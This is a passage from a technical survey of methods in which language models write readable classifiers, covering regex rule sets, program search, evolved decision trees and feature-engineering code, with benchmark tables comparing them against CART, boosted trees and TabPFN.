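*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system that revises a rule set without boosting. In the experiments, the rules are regular expressions. A language model writes an initial set from a task description and some examples. The system then runs the rules, groups the mistakes, and shows the model a sample from each group. The model can add, change or delete rules.

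RuleChef keeps a revision only if it raises precision or doesn't lower F1 on validation examples kept out of the rule-writing prompts. When two rules give different answers, RuleChef uses the one with the higher priority, or, if they tie, the one with the higher precision on the validation examples. It discounts precision more when a rule has made fewer predictions, so a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 counts as about 34% precise, while one that was right 95 times out of 100 counts as about 89%. At the end, it drops any rule whose removal doesn't lower F1.

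The main test was finding personal information in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Some types, such as dates and case numbers, follow regular patterns. Others, such as people and organisations, depend on meaning. Kovács and colleagues added one part of the system at a time and measured F1 on both groups:

| Version | Patterned types | Types that depend on meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
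| Single request | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With revisions | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With revisions and the validation check | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| With a coordinating model, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| With a coordinating model, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Without the validation check, revision worsened results on the patterned types, because the model wrote rules that fitted the mistakes it had just seen. The coordinating model reviews the whole set of rules and merges those that overlap. After eight rounds, it had cut the set to nine rules with little or no loss. Each row reports a single run, and repeated runs differed by about three points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

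On 127 complete judgments, a set of 22 rules found 72% of the personal information with a precision of 74%. A neural network trained for the task found 92% with a precision of 84%. The rules miss too much personal information to anonymise documents without a human check. However, they take only 0.6 milliseconds per short passage, while asking a language model directly takes about 1.5 seconds.

Readable rules are also easy to correct. One rule for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as 1432/03, so Kovács and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction never to match that pattern. The repair round, which also fixed two other faults, took 92 seconds and raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. Someone has to read the rules closely to notice such faults, even when an AI agent wrote them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning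 and collaboration*, 2026) were not fully confident that the regular expressions in the METR investigation mentioned earlier matched their design, because AI agents had written most of the details.

Kovács and colleagues also used RuleChef to tell apart bank customers' questions, such as "Where is my card?" and "What is the exchange rate?" The 126 rules it wrote had a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%, so they were nearly always right when they gave an answer but gave none for more than a third of the questions.

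Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef and CLIPPER on five types of question from this collection, using the same model for both. CLIPPER learned a separate rule set for each type and chose the type with the highest score. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs, by 30 percentage points on average. RuleChef's revisions usually replaced its initial rules with one broad pattern per type, and these patterns matched only about half of the questions. When no rule matched, Kumar and colleagues assigned the most common type, which was usually wrong.

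The test shows that CLIPPER is much better than RuleChef when every question must be classified. RuleChef's individual rules may still be accurate, since it is designed to give no answer when no rule applies and can pass those questions to a language model. For a company that wants cheap rules to handle the easy half of its traffic, precision on that half matters more than overall error.

### Proposing whole programs and checking them

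Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, ask for complete programs and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. They start from a classical result about learning short programs. Suppose that some program of L characters, from an alphabet of A characters, classifies every possible input correctly. A search goes through all programs from the shortest upwards and stops at the first that fits m random examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

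- Error on new inputs ≤ (L × ln A + ln(2L² / δ)) / m

The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, but the number of programs to check grows exponentially. With 128 possible characters, there are about 10²¹ programs of ten characters. The guarantee is also weak for small datasets. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives no useful bound for programs longer than 38 characters.

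LLM-PV uses a language model to suggest likely programs instead of checking every possible one. The model receives 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs. LLM-PV runs these on another 100 examples and picks the one with the fewest errors. It doesn't show the model the validation results, so this is repeated sampling with a validation set. One hundred validation examples are enough to recognise an exact solution, because a program that is right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of classifying all of them correctly.

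By the formula for repeated sampling, about 45% of the model's programs must be good for five attempts to have a 95% chance of including a good one. The model therefore has to do most of the searching before it submits anything, and being able to run code during the search helps a great deal.

Singhal and colleagues used 13 yes-or-no tasks on long strings of digits or symbols. This table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them. The baselines include decision-tree methods, a genetic algorithm and small language models, all trained or fine-tuned on the same 200 examples:

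| Task | GPT-5, can run code | GPT-5, cannot run code | Best trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 unknown digits out of 100 | 100 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| Palindromes | 100 | 50.0 | 87.1 |
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 79.9 | 52.7 |
| Prime numbers | 100 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| Numbers that become prime when 47 is added | 80.6 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.2 |

Parity is the task of determining whether the number of 1s among certain digits of a string is odd or even. Trained networks struggle with it because knowing only some of those digits doesn't help predict the answer, so a network can't learn the rule one digit at a time. More data didn't solve the problem. A small network trained on 100,000 examples fitted them perfectly but was right on only 50.7% of new strings. A program can use ordinary algebra to work out which digits count, since each example gives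 one equation about them.

The prime number task shows how the search proceeds. All the numbers have 100 digits and end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit doesn't show which are prime. In one recorded run with 100 examples, GPT-5 began with simple rules about final digits and digit sums. It then tried remainders after division by small numbers, which fitted most of the examples. Next it tried the Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime, and this matched every label.

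GPT-5 recognised from 100 examples that the labels might mean "prime" and wrote down a primality test it already knew. When the hidden rule is instead whether the number plus 47 is prime, the correct program is only a few characters longer, but accuracy falls to 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues see that figure as a sign that the model isn't just repeating familiar patterns, and it does beat the trained baselines. But an exact program would score 100%, so the drop also suggests that the method works best when the hidden rule is well known.

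Every method fails on the SHA-256 task. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs. The correct program is short, but the examples give no clue to it, and no wrong guess looks better than another.

LLM-PV also loses its advantage over trained models on ordinary tables. Singhal and colleagues tested it on five, again with 100 training and 100 validation examples, and rescaled and shifted the columns so that the language model would not recognise the data. LLM-PV had the highest accuracy on one, the mushroom table. Its average accuracy over the five was 80.7%, compared with 79.4% for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 81.2% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many tables.

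## Decision trees evolved with language-model crossover and mutation

A decision tree classifies an example by asking questions one at a time, with each answer determining the next question. In a rule set several rules can vote on the same example, but a tree sends each example down a single path to a single answer. This tree has three questions and predicts whether a loan applicant will repay:

```python
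def will_repay(savings, loan, repaid_before):
    if savings > 5000:
        return loan <= 20000
    return repaid_before
```

For applicants with more than $5,000 in savings, the second question is about the size of the loan. For everyone else, it is whether they have repaid a loan before. The tree has a depth of two because no applicant answers more than two questions. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 questions and 2ᵈ final answers, called leaves.

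### Greedy and exact construction

CART, the standard algorithm, builds a tree from the top down. It tries every possible first question, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and does the same in each branch. It measures separation with Gini impurity:

- Gini impurity = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. The impurity is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes. CART picks the question that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by the number of examples in each branch.

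This greedy approach can miss the best tree. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four switch positions are equally common. Splitting on either switch alone leaves an even mix in both branches, so the impurity stays at 0.5. If an irrelevant third column happens to divide the examples into halves that are 60% and 40% on, the impurity falls to 0.48, and CART splits on that column first. With a depth limit of two, each branch then has room for only one switch, and the tree is right about 60% of the time, while a tree that split on both switches would always be right.

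Exact algorithms avoid this by searching for the best tree as a whole, but the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. With 100 possible questions, there are 10¹⁴ ways to fill the seven places in a tree of depth three, and 10³⁰ ways to fill the fifteen places at depth four. Exact algorithms can rule out most of these trees without checking them, but they are practical only for small trees and fairly small tables.

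### Random crossover and mutation

Genetic programming is a compromise between the two. *Lossless Fitness Inheritance in Genetic Algorithms for Decision Trees*, by Kalles and Papagelis, describes GATree, which starts with random one-question trees. Mutation replaces a question, changes the answer at a leaf, or turns a question into a leaf. Crossover swaps a random branch of one tree with a random branch of another. The fitness function rewards accuracy and penalises size.

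These operations ignore what the columns mean. Crossover might move a branch that begins with "savings > 8,000?" to a part of the tree that only people with less than $5,000 in savings reach, where the answer is always no. Mutation is as likely to add a question about owning a telephone as one about income.

### How LLEGO changes a tree

LLEGO, described in *Decision Tree Induction through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar, 2025), replaces the random changes with requests to a language model. (This is a different Liu from the one who developed EoH.) The search begins with 25 CART trees, each fitted to a random quarter of the training data. Each prompt describes the task, gives the name and range of every column and the balance of classes, and includes four earlier trees written as nested text, but no rows of data.

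For crossover, LLEGO picks the four parents at random, favouring those with high fitness, and lists them with their scores. It then adds a target score slightly above the best parent's, and the model writes a tree to go with it:

- Target = best + α × (best − worst), with α = 0.1

Here is an example with two parents instead of four. Suppose the training data cover 100 past applicants:

| Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
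|---|---|---|
| Savings over $5,000, loan up to $20,000 | 25 | 5 |
| Savings over $5,000, larger loan | 2 | 22 |
| Lower savings, repaid a loan before | 15 | 5 |
| Lower savings, never repaid a loan | 8 | 18 |

The end of the prompt would look roughly like this, where a value of 1 predicts repayment:

```text
fitness: 0.60, tree:
{"savings": {
    "<= 5000": {"repaid_before": {"<= 0.5": {"value": 0},
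                                  "> 0.5": {"value": 1}}},
    "> 5000": {"value": 1}}}
fitness: 0.70, tree:
{"savings": {
    "<= 5000": {"value": 0},
    "> 5000": {"loan": {"<= 20000": {"value": 1},
                        "> 20000": {"value": 0}}}}}
fitness: 0.71, tree:
```

The first parent predicts that everyone with savings will repay, and the second predicts that everyone without savings will default. A good offspring takes the `repaid_before` branch from the first and the `loan` branch from the second. The result is the three-question tree at the start, which classifies 80 of the 100 applicants correctly. Random crossover could produce the same tree, but only if it happened to swap the right branches. A language model can also adjust a threshold or add a question that neither parent has.

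The target can be too ambitious. Offspring improved as Liu and colleagues raised α from −0.25 to 0.1, but were worse at 0.25.

For mutation, LLEGO picks four parents with equal probability, leaves out their scores and requests a "diverse" tree. It generates several candidates and favours those to which the language model gave a low probability, p:

- Chance of keeping a candidate ∝ exp(−ln p / τ), with τ = 10

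A candidate with ln p = −40 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to survive this step as one with ln p = −20. In a test with 1,000 offspring of one tree, the less probable ones tended to differ more from their parent (correlation of −0.85). Longer text also tends to have a lower probability, so the formula may partly favour bigger trees.

Each generation adds 25 trees from crossover and 25 from mutation. LLEGO discards badly formed answers, about one in eight, and keeps the 25 distinct trees, old or new, with the highest training fitness. After 25 generations, it returns the tree that scores highest on validation data.

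### Accuracy and search efficiency

Liu and colleagues tested LLEGO with GPT-3.5 on 12 public tables, seven for classification and five for predicting a number. They used only 20% of each table for training, to make differences between methods easier to see, and split the rest equally between validation and testing. Every method had ten minutes per run and a depth limit of three or four. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, in per cent. They are averages over the seven classification tables:

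| Method | Type | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | greedy | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| C4.5 | greedy | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| DL8.5 | exact | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| GOSDT | exact | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| GATree | random evolution | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| LLEGO | language-model evolution | 76.2 | 76.8 |

(The GATree here is a newer Python library with the same name.) LLEGO came first on four of the seven tables at depth three and on all seven at depth four, although its lead was often smaller than the variation between runs. On the five tables where the target was a number, it had the lowest error on two at depth three and three at depth four.

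The exact methods did worse than CART, probably because the tree that best fits a small training set also fits its noise. At depth four, DL8.5's score fell by 16% between training and test data, compared with 4% for LLEGO. LLEGO's advantage therefore comes from how well its trees work on new data rather than from a closer fit to the training data.

LLEGO also needs far fewer trees than random evolution. Liu and colleagues expanded GATree's search at depth four to 19,200 trees, compared with 1,250 for LLEGO. GATree's average rose to 75.3%, but it still scored below LLEGO on six of the seven tables. The larger GATree search took 13 minutes per run and LLEGO took seven, while the greedy methods took less than a fifth of a second.

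The search was less efficient without crossover, without mutation, or with two parents instead of four. A version with a single prompt of the "improve the solution" type averaged 75.2% at depth four, about the same as CART. LLEGO's population becomes less varied over time, which can waste evaluations. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), which applies language-model crossover to code, warns that two very similar parents produce near-copies of themselves.

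### Without the column names

Liu and colleagues also replaced the column names with codes such as `X_4` and removed the description of the task. They tested this version on five of the classification tables and describe its results as similar to the full system's. But the comparison with CART on the same five tables is less flattering:

| Method | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLEGO | 69.0 | 69.9 |
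| LLEGO without meanings | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| CART | 68.3 | 67.7 |

Without the meanings, LLEGO has essentially no lead over CART. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with CLIPPER's rules. LLEGO's lead could still come from its language model having seen these public tables in training, but LLEGO also beat CART by 1.3 and 1.6 points on two private medical datasets. On those datasets, it beat GATree by only 0.4 points.

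### Newer models

With GPT-4, LLEGO's average at depth four rose from 76.8% to 77.1%, with gains on four tables and a loss on one. Later work has mostly given the model more freedom. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) uses a coding agent without a population or crossover. The agent studies the data, fits trees with ordinary algorithms, prunes or replaces branches, and checks the results on validation data. It can also create new columns for the tree to use.

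With GPT-5, the agent's trees beat carefully tuned CART trees on 16 of 17 small tables and lost by 0.1% on the other. Each tree cost at most $0.30. When GPT-5 had to write its tree in a single reply, the results were much worse on all three tables tested, and also worse than tuned CART on each. Removing the descriptions of the data clearly hurt the results on only one of the three.

A newer model isn't always better at this. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the same three tables, though Yakushev and colleagues had written the prompt for GPT-5. *FORESTLLM* (2026), in which a language model chooses questions for collections of trees, attributes differences between models to their reasoning ability and not just to how recent their knowledge is. Yakushev and colleagues did not run LLEGO, so it is unclear whether evolution would help an agent that can already test its own trees.

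### Trees written with no data

If column names are so useful, a model might be able to write a tree from them alone. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) gave four models the column names, the quantity to predict and one example tree from another task. They compared the resulting trees, limited to a depth of two, with optimised trees fitted to the data in 15 small tables.

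On average, the trees fitted to data scored 0.15 to 0.22 higher in F1, depending on the model. The models' trees did better on four of the 15 tables, including two private medical ones. On one of these, about knee injuries, GPT-4o's tree had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.49 for the fitted trees. But that table has only 34 patients, so each test used about 11 of them.

On the voting records of members of the US Congress, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trees had a typical balanced accuracy of 10%, and swapping their two labels would have raised it to 90%. The trees used a good question but had the labels reversed, an error that a handful of labelled examples would have revealed.

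Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, imitate CART more closely. At each point in the tree, GPT-4o mini proposes a question for every column and guesses the class probabilities in each branch. An ordinary program calculates the impurities from these guesses and picks a question. Without data it can't weight the branches by size, so it combines their impurities G₁ and G₂ with a harmonic mean:

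- Combined impurity = 2G₁G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)

This favours lopsided questions, although Carrasco and colleagues say it penalises them. Impurities of 0.1 and 0.5 combine to 0.17, while 0.3 and 0.3 combine to 0.3, so the program ranks the lopsided question higher even though both pairs have the same plain average.

They compared these trees with CART trees trained on different amounts of data. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with a depth limit of seven:

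| Task | No data | CART, 4 examples | CART, 32 examples | CART, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Liver damage | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Credit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Presidential approval | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Sunny or rainy weather | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The model's knowledge helped a lot on a famous dataset about diabetes, a much-studied disease, but it didn't help predict which Chileans approved of their president in 2024, after the model's training data ended.

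Combining prior knowledge with a few examples works better than using either alone. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) ask a model for single questions with confidence scores, then use labelled examples to arrange them into a tree. The model also reviews the answer at each leaf. With two examples per class, this method averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight tables, compared with 63.7% for CART, 62.6% for Knauer's method and 56.4% for Carrasco's. On one table, CART needed only six examples to overtake Knauer's and Carrasco's methods, which use no data, but on the diabetes data it still trailed Knauer's with 32 examples. Qiu and colleagues also found that models write better single questions than whole paths through a tree.

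### Depth, prompt length and bias

A depth limit caps a tree's size however long the search runs, so a tree of depth four has at most 15 questions. The limit's effect on accuracy depends on the task. In experiments by Carrasco and colleagues, raising CART's limit from three to seven with all the data increased its accuracy on the weather task from 86% to 94%, but lowered it on the credit task from 76% to 71%. When LLEGO's limit went from three to four, its error in predicting car prices halved. According to a theoretical bound from Qiu and colleagues, each extra level roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, which is a reason to keep trees shallow when data are scarce.

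Even a shallow tree can be hard to read. LLEGO's experiments encode categories as numbers, so a tree for credit data can contain the test "purpose <= 5.5", which readers can't interpret without knowing which number stands for which purpose. One parent tree in a published prompt splits on whether the applicant has a telephone but predicts the same class either way.

Prompts grow with both the number of parents and the number of columns. Four parents of depth four can add up to 60 questions to a prompt that also lists the columns. Carrasco's method uses especially many tokens because it makes separate requests about each column at every point in the tree. Qiu and colleagues found that it used 108,000 tokens for the diabetes table, which has eight columns, and 454,000 for a spam table with 57. Their own method used 3,300 and 6,400.

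The model's prior knowledge can also be wrong or unfair. Yakushev and colleagues found that misleading descriptions of the data made their agent's trees worse. Liu and colleagues tested for racial bias on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. They compared the share of actual reoffenders that each tree identified among Black defendants and among others. The gap was 31 percentage points for LLEGO and 19 to 26 points for the greedy and exact methods. LLEGO's gap varied by about 7 points between runs, so it may not be worse than the others. Penalizing the gap in LLEGO's fitness function reduced it to 16 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

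## Feature-engineering code for tabular prediction

Most decision trees compare one column with one number at a time, which makes some simple patterns hard to express. Here are four invented loan applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Loan | Job began | Applied | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $4,000 | 2010 | 2016 | yes |
| B | $30,000 | $18,000 | 2015 | 2017 | no |
| C | $80,000 | $24,000 | 2018 | 2023 | yes |
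| D | $100,000 | $70,000 | 2023 | 2024 | no |

Sorting by any of the four number columns leaves the answers alternating between yes and no. A tree therefore needs three questions to classify four people, and its thresholds would mean little for a fifth. Two lines of code fix this:

```python
table["loan_to_income"] = table["loan"] / table["income"]
table["years_in_job"] = table["applied"] - table["job_began"]
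```

The ratios are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, and the years in the job are 6, 2, 5 and 1. A single question about either new column separates the classes, such as whether the loan is less than half the applicant's income. Code that turns a raw input into a number like this is called a feature function, and writing it is called feature engineering.

The new columns are readable, but the predictor that uses them may not be. Most of the studies below use software such as XGBoost or CatBoost to train boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees. Others use neural networks. With either, a reader can check how the code calculates `loan_to_income` but can't easily follow how the predictor used it to reject applicant B. The whole classifier is readable only if the predictor trained on the new columns is also simple, such as a small tree.

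### Code, a reason and a test

*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced CAAFE, a system whose loop later systems build on. CAAFE gives a language model a written description of the table, ten random rows, and each column's name, type and share of missing values. The model then writes Python code that adds or removes columns, with a comment above each new column that names it and explains why it should help.

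CAAFE then trains a predictor with and without the change and compares the two on ten random splits of the training data. It keeps the change if accuracy and AUC improve on average. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the code crashes, CAAFE gives the model the error message in the next round. CAAFE stops after ten rounds.

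The average AUC on 14 small tables rose from 0.798 to 0.822 when GPT-4 wrote the code and an early version of TabPFN made the predictions. But more than three quarters of that gain came from one table, where the task is to predict whether X won a tic-tac-toe game from the final board. The description included the rule for winning, and GPT-4 wrote code that counted completed lines. About another tenth of the gain came from predicting which way a balance scale tips, which can also be calculated with a short formula.

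On the other 12 tables, the average gain in AUC was 0.003, while AUC typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between splits. That variation overstates the uncertainty in the gain, because every method used the same splits, but the gain is still very small.

The comments in the generated code can help a reader spot a bad feature. Hollmann and colleagues made up a table of people's names and asked GPT-4 for features that would predict whether each person was a doctor or a nurse. GPT-4 suggested checking whether the name ended in "a" and gave a possible gender bias as the reason in its comment. Hollmann and colleagues also warn that a comment can sound logical but be wrong.

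### Feedback from trees and an evolving population

CAAFE tests each proposal once and drops it if it fails. OCTree keeps working on the same feature and gives the model more information about what happened. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Feature Generation for Tabular Data via LLMs with Decision Tree Reasoning*, describe these steps:

1. The language model suggests a name for a useful new column, such as "Smoking Status".
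2. It writes a rule that calculates this column from the existing ones.
3. OCTree trains the predictor with the new column and records its validation score.
4. OCTree also fits an ordinary decision tree, at most four questions deep, and writes it out as if-else text.
5. The model sees the earlier rules with their scores and trees, and writes a new rule.

The whole training set would usually be far too long for a prompt, so the tree summarises which columns and thresholds matter in it. On a table about electricity prices, features written with feedback from scores alone cut XGBoost's error from 8.3% to 6.9%. Adding the trees to the feedback cut it to 6.7%. The trees also helped slightly on three other tables, but on all four the extra improvement was smaller than the variation between random splits.

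Sometimes a language model's most useful suggestion is a column that nobody has collected yet. For a table of clinical trials, the model proposed "Age", and accuracy improved when Nam and colleagues added real ages from the US National Library of Medicine.

*LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) keeps a population of candidate programs instead of a single sequence of attempts. It organises them into islands and clusters as FunSearch does, and uses FunSearch's formula to favour high-scoring clusters. Each program can add several columns to the table, and its fitness is the validation score of a predictor trained on the expanded table. The prompt includes successful earlier programs. It also includes an instruction to create complex features, because language models tend to write simple ones.

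### TabDAG and its search-free control

*TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of the recent tests. Its system stores each candidate set of features as a graph of up to ten small pieces of code, some of which use the outputs of others. The language model proposes an edit to the graph. Before training a predictor, the system checks the edit for obvious faults, such as a reference to a missing column, and it rejected about a third of all proposals this way. Of the candidates it evaluated, 20% failed, compared with 28% when the model rewrote the features as ordinary Python.

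TabDAG also checks for leakage, where a feature reveals the answer for its own row. For example, a feature might replace each applicant's town with the town's repayment rate. If only one applicant comes from a town, that rate shows whether that applicant repaid. TabDAG changes the answer in individual rows and rejects the feature if its value for the same row changes.

The main experiment paired each of ten tables with three predictors: CatBoost, a neural network called TabM, and TabPFN-3. For each of the 30 pairs, TabDAG and LLM-FE each tested 100 candidates from Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison also included OpenFE, an older tool that tries standard combinations of columns without a language model.

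TabDAG's features beat the raw columns in 26 of the 30 combinations. The improvement was statistically significant in 19, compared with 18 for OpenFE and 15 for LLM-FE. Most gains were tiny, however. Volkova and colleagues set a threshold for the smallest difference worth counting, based on how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. For two-class accuracy, it was 0.28 percentage points. The typical gain was about two thirds of the threshold, but the four largest were five to nine times the threshold.

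TabDAG ranked above LLM-FE and OpenFE on average, but the differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The error bars show only the variation from retraining the predictor on the same features. When Volkova and colleagues repeated some of the searches, the scores changed by a median of 0.0024, about as much as the typical gain.

They also tested how much of the gain required a search at all. They asked the same model 16 separate times for its best features, with no feedback. The table shows results for four of the ten tables with CatBoost. The scores are R² on validation data, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average:

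| Table | Raw columns | Average single request | Best of 16 | TabDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-wing noise | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.947 |
| Concrete strength | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Protein structure | 0.610 | 0.641 | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| Miami house prices | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.926 | 0.928 |

Across all ten tables, the best of 16 proposals achieved a median of 79% of TabDAG's gain, and it matched or beat TabDAG on three. A single request was much less reliable and did worse than the raw columns on half the tables. Testing several proposals is therefore essential, but evolving them adds much less. The remaining 21% may be partly luck, because TabDAG chose from 100 candidates instead of 16.

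TabDAG's searches cost about $6 in model calls per combination, and LLM-FE's cost about $2. For most of these tables, 16 independent requests and a validation set would be a sensible starting point.

### Three more designs from 2026

In LLM-FE, a useless feature can survive because it belongs to the same program as a good one. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (Thompson, Ştefănescu et al., 2026) avoids this by scoring every feature separately. Each candidate has exactly 15 features. The system runs the code for these features in order and then in reverse, to confirm that no feature needs another to run first.

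An ordinary program performs crossover by drawing features from two parents, favouring those with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributes to the predictions. The language model handles only mutation. Each generation of 20 candidates consists of the three best from the previous one, four made by crossover and 13 made by mutation.

Thompson and colleagues tested this on 24 tables with XGBoost. On the 16 classification tables with room for improvement, accuracy rose by a median of 2.2% of its starting value, compared with 0.8% in LLM-FE's published results. This is weak evidence about crossover, because they used GPT-5.6 Luna while the LLM-FE results came from GPT-3.5. A fairer test compared using SHAP values to pick features during crossover with picking them at random. SHAP values gave better test results on 11 tables, worse results on eight and the same on five.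 This split is close to what chance would produce, and there were no error bars or repeated runs.

The experiments do show how badly a search can overfit a small table:

| Table | Validation rows | Gain on validation data | Gain on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eucalyptus trees | 110 | 20.3% | −6.8% |
| Contraceptive choice | 221 | 14.9% | −7.1% |
| Jungle chess | 6,723 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Forest cover | 87,152 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

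The gains on the two small tables were apparently due to chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest scoring candidates on several different splits, as CAAFE and TabDAG already do.

Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, try to stop a search from settling on one type of feature. Their system, TopoFE, has five islands. They specialise in arithmetic between columns, statistics for groups of rows, changes over time, encodings of categories, and transformations of a single column. When an island stops improving, TopoFE chooses another island to help it, and the language model combines programs from the two. The choice depends on a weight for each pair of islands, which TopoFE updates after every exchange:

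- New weight = 0.7 × old weight + 0.3 × gain in fitness

TopoFE came first on 24 of 29 tables in a comparison with six other methods, all using XGBoost. Its lead over the runner-up was larger than both methods' standard deviations over five runs on only nine of those 24. The clearest wins included the balance-scale table and one about bicycle rentals.

Some of Li and Ramakrishnan's figures are also hard to reconcile with other studies. They report an accuracy of about 92.7% for both TopoFE and OpenFE on a well-known table of census incomes, but no method in the TabDAG experiments exceeded 87.5%. Volkova and colleagues report an AUC of 0.928 for CatBoost on the same table, so Li and Ramakrishnan's results may mix accuracy with AUC. LLM-FE's accuracy on jungle chess is 86.9% in Li and Ramakrishnan's tests, which used a small language model, but 96.9% in LLM-FE's own published results.

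*SymboLLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) starts with formulas found by a search instead of ideas from a language model. It sorts the columns by how strongly each correlates with the target, then takes overlapping groups of neighbouring columns. For each group, a traditional evolutionary search, with no language model, looks for a formula that predicts the target. A table with 20 columns produces 66 formulas in about four minutes. The language model then turns these into named features with a clearer meaning in only two to five calls, which saves money. One limitation is that two columns that matter only in combination can end up far apart in the sorted list, so few groups contain both.

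### Tabular foundation models as predictors and rivals

Tabular foundation models may make much of this work unnecessary. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN, one such model, is pretrained entirely on artificial tables. Given a new table, TabPFN uses the training rows as context and makes predictions without changing its weights. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables.

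*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports exceptions. TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on tables about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but lost on two large collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other.

The TabDAG experiments make it possible to compare better features with a better predictor. These are test scores, with R² for the first five tables and accuracy for the rest:

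| Table | CatBoost, raw | CatBoost, TabDAG features | TabPFN-3, raw | TabPFN-3, TabDAG features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US house prices | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Aircraft-wing noise | 0.946 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Protein structure | 0.615 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Concrete strength | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Miami house prices | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
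| Census incomes | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Particle physics | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.740 | 0.744 |
| Student dropout | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| Product categories | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.840 |

TabPFN-3 without new features beat CatBoost with TabDAG's features on nine of the ten tables. Four of those leads were too small to count by Volkova and colleagues' threshold, but several were large. On the protein table, TabDAG's features raised CatBoost's R² by 0.035, while switching to TabPFN-3 raised R² by about 0.15.

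TabDAG's features still helped TabPFN-3 slightly, raising its score on eight tables, four of them by more than the threshold. OpenFE's features lowered its score on six. The differences between the feature methods and the raw columns were statistically significant with CatBoost and TabM but not with TabPFN-3, probably because TabPFN-3 can already derive many of the useful combinations from the raw columns.

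Cheng and colleagues' results with an earlier version of TabPFN look similar. SymboLLM-FE's features improved the average result on five of six tables, but the gain was larger than the variation between runs on only one, about Tesla's share price. The error there fell from 2.39 to 2.16, and OpenFE reached 2.18 without a language model. On the credit table, SymboLLM-FE made no difference, while CAAFE raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.0%. Li and Ramakrishnan also tried TopoFE's features with TabPFN and got better results than with XGBoost, but they don't report TabPFN's results on the raw columns, so the improvement could come entirely from the better predictor.

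*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer release that none of these feature experiments used. If that release finds even more combinations by itself, the features will probably add less.

Feature code makes more sense when the predictor has to stay simple. In Hollmann and colleagues' tests, CAAFE raised the average AUC of logistic regression, which scores a row by a weighted sum of its columns, from 0.749 to 0.769, still below the 0.798 that TabPFN achieved on the raw columns. The main comparisons for the four 2026 systems all used boosted trees or neural networks, so they provide little evidence of how much modern feature code could improve a classifier that people can read from start to finish.

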